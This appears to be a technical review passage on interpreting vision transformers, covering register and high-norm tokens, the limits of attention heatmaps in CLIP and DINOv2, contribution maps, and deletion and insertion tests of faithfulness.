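Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, suggest instead that high-norm tokens, which they call outlier tokens, act as a "texture sink" that keeps background and texture information away from the other patches. They trained separate SAEs on registers and outlier tokens, using layer 8 of DINOv2-small with and without registers. A vision-language model then described the nine patches that most activated each SAE feature. Register features seemed to match high-level concepts, while outlier features matched backgrounds and textures.

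To test how much the features matter, they removed the five most active ones from each token's SAE reconstruction and measured how much the model's later representations changed. They repeated this with the five least active features. The table gives the fall in cosine similarity, in percent.

| SAE trained on | Top five removed | Bottom five removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
| Outlier tokens | 0.31 | 0.28 |
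| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

The outlier tokens in this study are probably not high-norm tokens in the usual sense. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, which is the share that Darcet and colleagues found above their cutoff in DINOv2-giant. Taking a fixed share always selects some tokens, even in a model without a separate high-norm group, and neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found such a group in DINOv2-small. The texture labels may well describe the highest-norm tokens at layer 8 of DINOv2-small, but they are not evidence about the overwritten patches in DINOv2-giant or OpenCLIP.

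Removing the bottom five features from the registers did almost as much damage as removing the top five, so the result hardly depends on which features are removed. This may be because each SAE keeps only six active features per token, according to the paper's account of the training runs. If the bottom five come from those six, the two sets share four features. If they come from the inactive features, removing them changes nothing, and the 47.05% comes from replacing the registers with their reconstructions. Those reconstructions are poor, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the originals. The reported comparison doesn't include a condition that inserts the reconstructions with no features removed, which would show how much of the damage they cause.

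Varma and colleagues accept that the meaning of the removed features isn't the main cause of the drop in similarity. They propose that the registers jointly store information, with enough redundancy to tolerate the loss of one. Replacing one register with its average lowered similarity by about 0.01, while replacing two lowered it by about 0.50.

Another possibility is that one register matters most. In Parodi's experiments on small DINOv2 with registers, the four registers together received 17.9% of the class token's attention, and the second register alone received 16.1%. Zeroing only that register lowered classification accuracy by 4.9 points, while zeroing any other single register lowered it by less than 0.2. If Varma and colleagues replaced the registers in order, the sudden drop may have occurred when they reached the second one. Replacing that register first would distinguish the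 two explanations.

The remaining finding is that poor copies of the registers disturb DINOv2-small far more than equally poor copies of a few high-norm patch tokens do. This agrees with Parodi's control, in which zeroing four random patches had a negligible effect. The difference in sensitivity doesn't show that registers store concepts or that high-norm tokens store texture.

Varma and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis on larger models, for which they have already trained SAEs at layers 4, 8 and 11. But Jiang and colleagues found that the high norms in DINOv2 ViT-L first appear at layer 17, so testing the texture hypothesis in that model would need an SAE from a layer later than those.

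## When a heatmap over patches explains the output

People often explain a vision transformer's output by drawing the class token's attention weights over the picture as a heatmap. They read the bright patches as the regions that produced the output. That reading depends on four premises:

1. The model's output is the class token's final vector.
2. This vector is mainly a weighted sum of patch features from the layers shown in the map.
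3. The attention weight on a patch measures how much that patch contributes.
4. A patch token stands for its own place in the image.

CLIP satisfies the first premise because the projected class token is its entire image representation. Some other models don't satisfy it. For example, DINOv2's pretrained classifier takes both the class token and the average of the last layer's patch tokens, so some patch content reaches its output without passing through the class token (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, *The Explainability Illusion*, 2026).

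Even in CLIP, users usually want to explain a score rather than a vector. They want to know why a photo matched "dog" better than "frisbee", and the answer depends on the text as well as the image. The attention map is the same for both captions, so it can't explain why one scored higher.

### Whether the patches supply the final vector

In 2025, Lappe and Giese tested whether the image representation is a weighted average of local patch features, with the class token's attention as the weights. They call this the patch integration assumption. They studied DINOv2 with registers in four sizes: small (21 million parameters), base (86 million), large (300 million) and giant (1.1 billion). For one head of the last attention layer, they write the class token's update as

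$$o = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

where $a$ is an attention weight and $v$ a value vector. An attention map over the image shows only the weights in the first sum.

On photographs from COCO, the small and base models gave most of this attention to patches, while the large and giant models gave more to registers. The giant model gave most of it to patches in some images and almost none to them in others.

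A token can receive a large attention weight and still add little to the update, so Lappe and Giese also recomputed the update from one kind of token at a time, setting the attention to the other kind to zero. They used CKA to compare each result with the full update. In the small and base models, the patch-only update aligned almost perfectly with the full one. This alignment weakened as the models grew, and in the giant model the register-only update matched better.

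To see what this means for an attention map, put the full updates for many images in the rows of $X$, and split them into a patch part and a register part, $X = X_p + X_r$. The dot products between all pairs of images are then

$$XX^\top = X_pX_p^\top + X_rX_r^\top + X_pX_r^\top + X_rX_p^\top$$

An attention map over patches helps explain only the first term. If that term's pattern differs from the total's, the map can't show why the model treats two images as alike.

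Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full class-token output, using one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and tested it on patch-only and register-only outputs. Accuracy on the patch-only outputs was poor in the two larger models. This is weaker evidence than the CKA result because registers may add a large constant that the classifier learned to rely on. Removing that constant would lower accuracy even if the patches held all the information about the image. CKA subtracts the average over images, so a missing constant can't explain the poor alignment.

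For one image, Lappe and Giese compared the patch part of the giant model's update with the total update and found a cosine similarity of −0.0092. The attention map for this image looked clean, but the patch content weighted by that map was almost perpendicular to the layer's output. They note that the mismatch isn't this large for every image.

If the total is the sum of a patch part $p$ and a register part $r$, the cosine between the total and $p$ has the same sign as $\lVert p\rVert^2 + p\cdot r$. A very long register part perpendicular to $p$ would make the cosine small but keep it positive. The negative cosine therefore means that the register part has a component opposite to $p$ that slightly more than cancels it. For example, $p = (1, 0)$ and $r = (-1.05, 5)$ add up to $(-0.05, 5)$, whose cosine with $p$ is −0.01.

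Removing the registers doesn't solve the problem, because the class token also keeps its own earlier state. Lappe and Giese examined the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers, and compared the length of the vector that the patches add to the class token in the last layer with the length of the class token's vector entering that layer. Both contributed in the three smaller models, but the earlier state dominated in the giant model. The class token's direction also changed sharply at the last layer in the smaller models, while in the giant model it was already close to final one layer earlier. The giant model's last attention layer therefore makes only a small correction to the class token, and an attention map from that layer describes just that correction.

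A long vector may vary little between images, so Lappe and Giese repeated the CKA comparison using either the patch part or the earlier state. In the larger models, the patch part again matched the full output poorly. They found no such mismatch in the small and base models, so the patch integration assumption seems reasonable for those.

### The same assumption in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues found in 2023 that the direct effects in OpenCLIP are concentrated in the last four attention layers, and that the class token's attention to itself has little effect. Most of the image-specific content in the final vector therefore seems to come from patch positions in those four layers.

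This supports a map that sums contributions from the last four layers. A map of the last layer alone omits the other three, whose contributions are already in the class token's own state when the last block starts. That state was the dominant part in DINOv2-giant. The choice of layer also changes how the map looks, since *HERO* found that early and late attention maps in CLIP form two distinct groups.

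Some of CLIP's patch tokens have high norms and can hold information about the whole image. A large total contribution from patch positions therefore doesn't mean the information was local.

Lappe and Giese tested only DINOv2, and a search found no similar test on CLIP, though one may exist. The test would recompute CLIP's last class-token update separately from ordinary patches, high-norm patches and the class token's earlier state, then compare each result with the full update. It would be most useful on the largest CLIP models, because in DINOv2 the assumption failed only at larger model sizes.

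### Attention weights and contributions

An attention weight shows how much of a token's value the class token takes, but not what that value contains. Suppose the text is "dog", and one head attends to a background patch and a patch on the dog. The third column gives the component of each projected value along the text vector (all numbers are invented).

| Token | Attention | Value along "dog" | Contribution |
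|---|---|---|---|
| Background patch | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Patch on the dog | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

The background patch is seven times brighter in the attention map, but it contributes less than a quarter as much to the score. An attention map also can't show when a patch lowers the score, because its weights are never negative.

High-norm tokens in CLIP probably behave like the background patch in the table, because the value matrix seems to filter out what makes them unusual. This fits another result from Jiang and colleagues, who found that moving the high-norm activations to an added token sharpened OpenCLIP's maps for finding objects but only slightly improved maps made from value vectors.

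Several methods try to improve on a plain attention map. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the following ones on CLIP in 2023.

**Raw attention** uses the class token's attention weights as they are. It ignores the values and the text.

**Rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, tries to account for the mixing of patches in earlier layers. It treats each block as if half of every token's new vector came from its old one and half from attention:

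$$R = \tilde A^{L}\tilde A^{L-1}\cdots\tilde A^{1}, \qquad \tilde A^{l} = \tfrac12\big(A^{l} + I\big)$$

Here $A^l$ is the attention matrix of block $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The class token's row of $R$ becomes the heatmap. If patch A attends to patch B with weight 0.4 in the first block, and the class token attends to patch A with weight 0.6 in the second, rollout halves both weights, and patch B gets $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$ through patch A. Rollout leaves out the values, the MLPs and the text. Its equal split between old and new content fits real ViTs poorly, because the relative size of the updates changes greatly with depth.

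**The method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf** (2021) starts from the score of a chosen class and works backwards through the network. It gives each attention weight a relevance and multiplies this by the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if the weight changed slightly. It drops negative products, averages the rest over heads and then combines the layers by matrix multiplication, much as rollout does, to produce a map that depends on the chosen class.

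**Source-token contributions** are the terms of the class token's sum, grouped by source token and compared with the text vector. They include both the attention weight and the value, and they can be negative.

Gandelsman and colleagues thresholded each map to get an outline, then compared the outlines with human annotations of 4,276 ImageNet photographs. Both scores are percentages.

| Method | Map depends on the text or class | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
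|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | No | 60.63 | 40.64 |
| Raw attention | No | 65.67 | 43.83 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf | Yes | 69.21 | 47.47 |
| Source-token contributions | Yes | 75.21 | 54.50 |

Source-token contributions scored about 11 mIoU points above raw attention. Rollout scored below raw attention even though it uses every layer, so including attention from more layers isn't enough if the method ignores the values that attention moves between tokens. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of using values from that of using the text. It also measures how well a map outlines the object, not whether CLIP used the object.

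### A token's position and the pixels beneath it

A contribution belongs to a token position, not to the pixels beneath it, because attention in earlier layers has already mixed information between patches.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured the effect of this mixing in ViT classifiers that explain their decisions through parts of an object, such as a bird's wing. These models report how much evidence each part supplied. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced the pixels of one part with a uniform colour and checked how much of its evidence remained. With $e_n(x)$ for the evidence credited to part $n$ in image $x$, and $x_{-n}$ for the image without that part, the retained share is

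$$\text{retained} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

In existing models, 75–95% of the evidence remained. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that it must have come from the rest of the image.

The formula may overstate the leakage, because it also counts evidence that is the same for every image. If a model gives a part 8 points of evidence whatever the image shows and another 2 points for its pixels, the retained share is 80% even with no leakage.

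A second test avoids this problem. Tomczyk and colleagues ran each part through the network without the other patches, so attention couldn't bring in information from them. On CUB-200, the set of bird photographs, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Part of the loss could come from giving the models unfamiliar input, but retraining the last blocks under the same restriction recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

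They then built a classifier that always processes each part alone and combines two parts only through explicit pair terms. Its stated evidence predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the existing models. This classifier uses DINOv2, and the tests did not cover CLIP's zero-shot classification. But CLIP's patches exchange information through the same kind of attention, so a contribution map from CLIP needs a similar check before anyone reads it as a map of pixels.

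### Comparing patches directly with text

Another kind of heatmap does not use the class token. It colours each patch by the cosine similarity between its projected vector and the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a dog". Schaffer and colleagues tested these maps on a large set of photographs with outlined objects. For each model, they measured the share of images in which the average score was higher on the object than on the background. For ordinary classifiers, they used the score for the correct class instead of text similarity.

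| Model | Object scores higher, % of images |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 98.4 |
| DeiT-S/16, supervised | 1.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 2.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 4.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/32 | 22.5 |

In CLIP, the background almost always matched the object's name better than the object did. A lack of training signal on the final patch vectors doesn't fully explain this inversion, because Schaffer and colleagues used the second-to-last layer for models with that problem. CLIP's particular training objective doesn't fully explain it either, because they also found the inversion in SigLIP, whose loss scores each image-caption pair separately.

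They argue that a model can classify well whether its patch map is normal or inverted, and prove this for a small one-layer transformer. For example, suppose patches on a dog in one model score 3 along the "dog" direction, and the last attention layer passes that direction on unchanged. Another model could store −3 in those patches and reverse the sign in its value matrix. With the keys adjusted to match, both models would give the class token the same vector, but their patch-text maps would be opposites.

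Inverting CLIP's heatmap wouldn't make it reliable, because whether a map is inverted can vary by class within one model. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the second-to-last layer had inverted maps for animals but no clear pattern for other objects. Patch-to-class contributions are a better starting point for CLIP, since Liu and colleagues found that they locate objects far better than final patch states do.

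### Why matching the object's outline is not enough

A heatmap is faithful if it shows what the model used, and overlap with an object's outline doesn't measure this. If CLIP labels a photo "waterbird" because of the water, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly against the bird's outline. A separate segmentation program could score well by outlining the bird perfectly, without any access to CLIP.

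A recurrent ViT shows a clear separation between locating an object and classifying it. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, used ImageNet labels to train a model that applies one block twelve times instead of using twelve different blocks. It reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a standard ViT-B trained the same way. Because every step uses the same weights, the researchers could follow the same attention head from step to step.

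They stopped the model after each step and applied its classifier. Accuracy stayed low at first and rose sharply after about six steps. They also checked, on 12,419 photographs, how often the brightest point of the class token's attention map fell inside the object's outline. The best head's success rate peaked around the middle steps, then declined while accuracy continued to rise.

The attention maps outlined objects best at steps where the model couldn't yet classify well, and less well at its most accurate steps. The low early accuracy may only mean that the final classifier can't decode the early class token, but the later decline in object overlap is evidence against using it as a measure of faithfulness.

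Byra and colleagues also measured which directions in the shared weight matrices mattered most to the loss at each step, separately for patch tokens and the class token. These directions stayed fairly stable across steps for patch tokens but changed more for the class token, especially in the value matrix and the first layer of the MLP. The same weights can therefore affect the class token differently at different depths, which is another reason not to treat the map from one step as explaining the whole computation. These results all come from a supervised model, not CLIP.

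### Deletion tests on CLIP

Deletion tests check a heatmap by removing pixels from the image, starting where the heatmap is brightest, and rerunning the model to record how quickly accuracy falls. Insertion tests add pixels in the same order and record how quickly accuracy rises. If the heatmap is faithful, average accuracy should be low during deletion and high during insertion.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, ran both tests on CLIP ViT-B/16 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each test changed 0.5% of the pixels per step for 100 steps. The table shows the average top-1 accuracy as a fraction, with the correct class name as the text. The last column shows the overlap with object outlines on a separate set of photographs.

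| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 0.001 |
| Rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 0.011 |
| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.049 | 0.248 |
| CLIPSurgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.347 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 0.287 |

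GAME combines attention with gradients and relevance, but it isn't the method from the 2023 comparison. MaskCLIP and CLIPSurgery compare patch vectors with text after changing CLIP's computation. CLIPSurgery's heatmaps overlapped best with the objects but did worse than Grad-ECLIP's on the deletion test. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIPSurgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first deletions don't single out the pixels that matter most. They also say that localization scores don't measure faithfulness.

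The table shows that raw attention and rollout did worse than the other methods here, but their negative values don't show that they are useless. The tests stop after half the pixels, so at every step but the last, a deletion image has more of the picture left than the matching insertion image. Even a random order would probably score below zero, and the table doesn't include one for comparison.

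Rollout also ranks low in other ViT results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removed all 196 patches one at a time, from most to least important and then in the reverse order. The score is the difference between the two average results, so a random order should score about zero. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and the other three methods scored between 0.34 and 0.38. Rollout therefore contains some information about which patches matter, but less than the other three methods.

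Zhao and colleagues developed Grad-ECLIP, so an independent comparison would be valuable. They also didn't test source-token contributions, which produced the best map in the 2023 outline test. That method therefore has no deletion score in this comparison, and combining the two tables into one ranking would be a mistake.

### A useful map can come from a changed computation

Grad-ECLIP also shows why a good deletion score doesn't make a map a description of CLIP's internal steps. For patch $i$ in the last layer, it computes

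$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\; \lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

where $v_{ic}$ is coordinate $c$ of the patch's value vector, $S$ is the image-text score, and $o_c$ is coordinate $c$ of the attention layer's output for the class token. If $\lambda_i$ were the actual attention weight, this would estimate the patch's positive contribution to the score, much as the contribution formula does.

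Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention weights were so concentrated on a few patches that the map looked like raw attention. They replaced these weights with query-key similarities rescaled to between 0 and 1, and used one attention head over all the coordinates instead of CLIP's twelve. The resulting map predicts better than the others which pixels CLIP's output depends on, but its weights are not the ones CLIP used.

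Adding more layers to the map made it worse. On a test of matching COCO captions to images, the difference between insertion and deletion was 0.033 with the last layer alone, 0.027 with the last two, −0.044 with four and −0.183 with eight. This is consistent with the finding that CLIP relies on its last four attention layers, because those layers can all contribute to the output while their token positions become less useful guides to the original pixels. Grad-ECLIP's changes to the weights may also distort earlier layers more.

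Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people predict CLIP's choices. They asked 34 participants which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Accuracy was 67.6% without the maps and 80.0% with them. Participants always did the task with maps second, so practice may account for some of the gain. The reported p-value of 0.032 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.066.

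### What to put in place of the deleted pixels

When a region of an image is deleted, something has to fill it, and the choice of fill affects the result. A black square on a bright beach creates a new edge, while a blurred patch may still reveal the object's colour. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine kinds of replacement on a pretrained ViT, using 6,000 heatmaps. The ranking of heatmap methods changed so much with the replacement that the paper concluded deletion was too sensitive to this choice to be reliable. Insertion was somewhat more stable.

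The problem is smaller if a conclusion holds for several replacements. Tomczyk and colleagues, for example, define their tests for a uniform colour, a blurred copy and noise. Removing random regions of the same size is also a useful control, because any large deletion can lower a score. For a claim about one feature, a realistic replacement is better than an empty patch. To test whether CLIP used the water behind a bird, one could replace the water with grass and leave the bird unchanged.

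Deletion can also miss a region that the model uses. If a photo contains two dogs, removing either one may leave the "dog" score almost unchanged because the other is enough. Removing both would show that the dogs matter, so it helps to test regions together as well as separately.

### What each result supports

Suppose CLIP matches a photo of a dog on a beach to the text "dog", and each of the following results points to the dog.

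An attention map supports the claim that the class token gave high weights to the token positions on the dog, in the layer and heads shown. The map would be the same if the image were scored against the text "beach" instead of "dog", and it doesn't show whether those tokens raised the "dog" score, lowered it or hardly affected it.

A **contribution map** supports the claim that the tokens at the highlighted positions added directly to the "dog" score through the layers included in the sum. The claim holds for this image, with later layers and the LayerNorm scale fixed. The map doesn't show that the information came from the dog's pixels, or how the score would change without them.

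When a **patch-text similarity map** highlights a dog, it shows only that the patch vectors on the dog were closer to the text vector than the others were. This would be unusual in unmodified CLIP, where the background normally scores higher. CLIP can answer correctly with either pattern, so the map alone is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

An **input-deletion test** supports a causal claim about pixels, namely that replacing the dog with a particular filling lowered the "dog" score by a measured amount. The claim is stronger if other fillings have a similar effect and replacing random regions of the same size doesn't. The test doesn't show which layers, heads or tokens carried the information, so explaining that also requires a contribution map or interventions inside the network.
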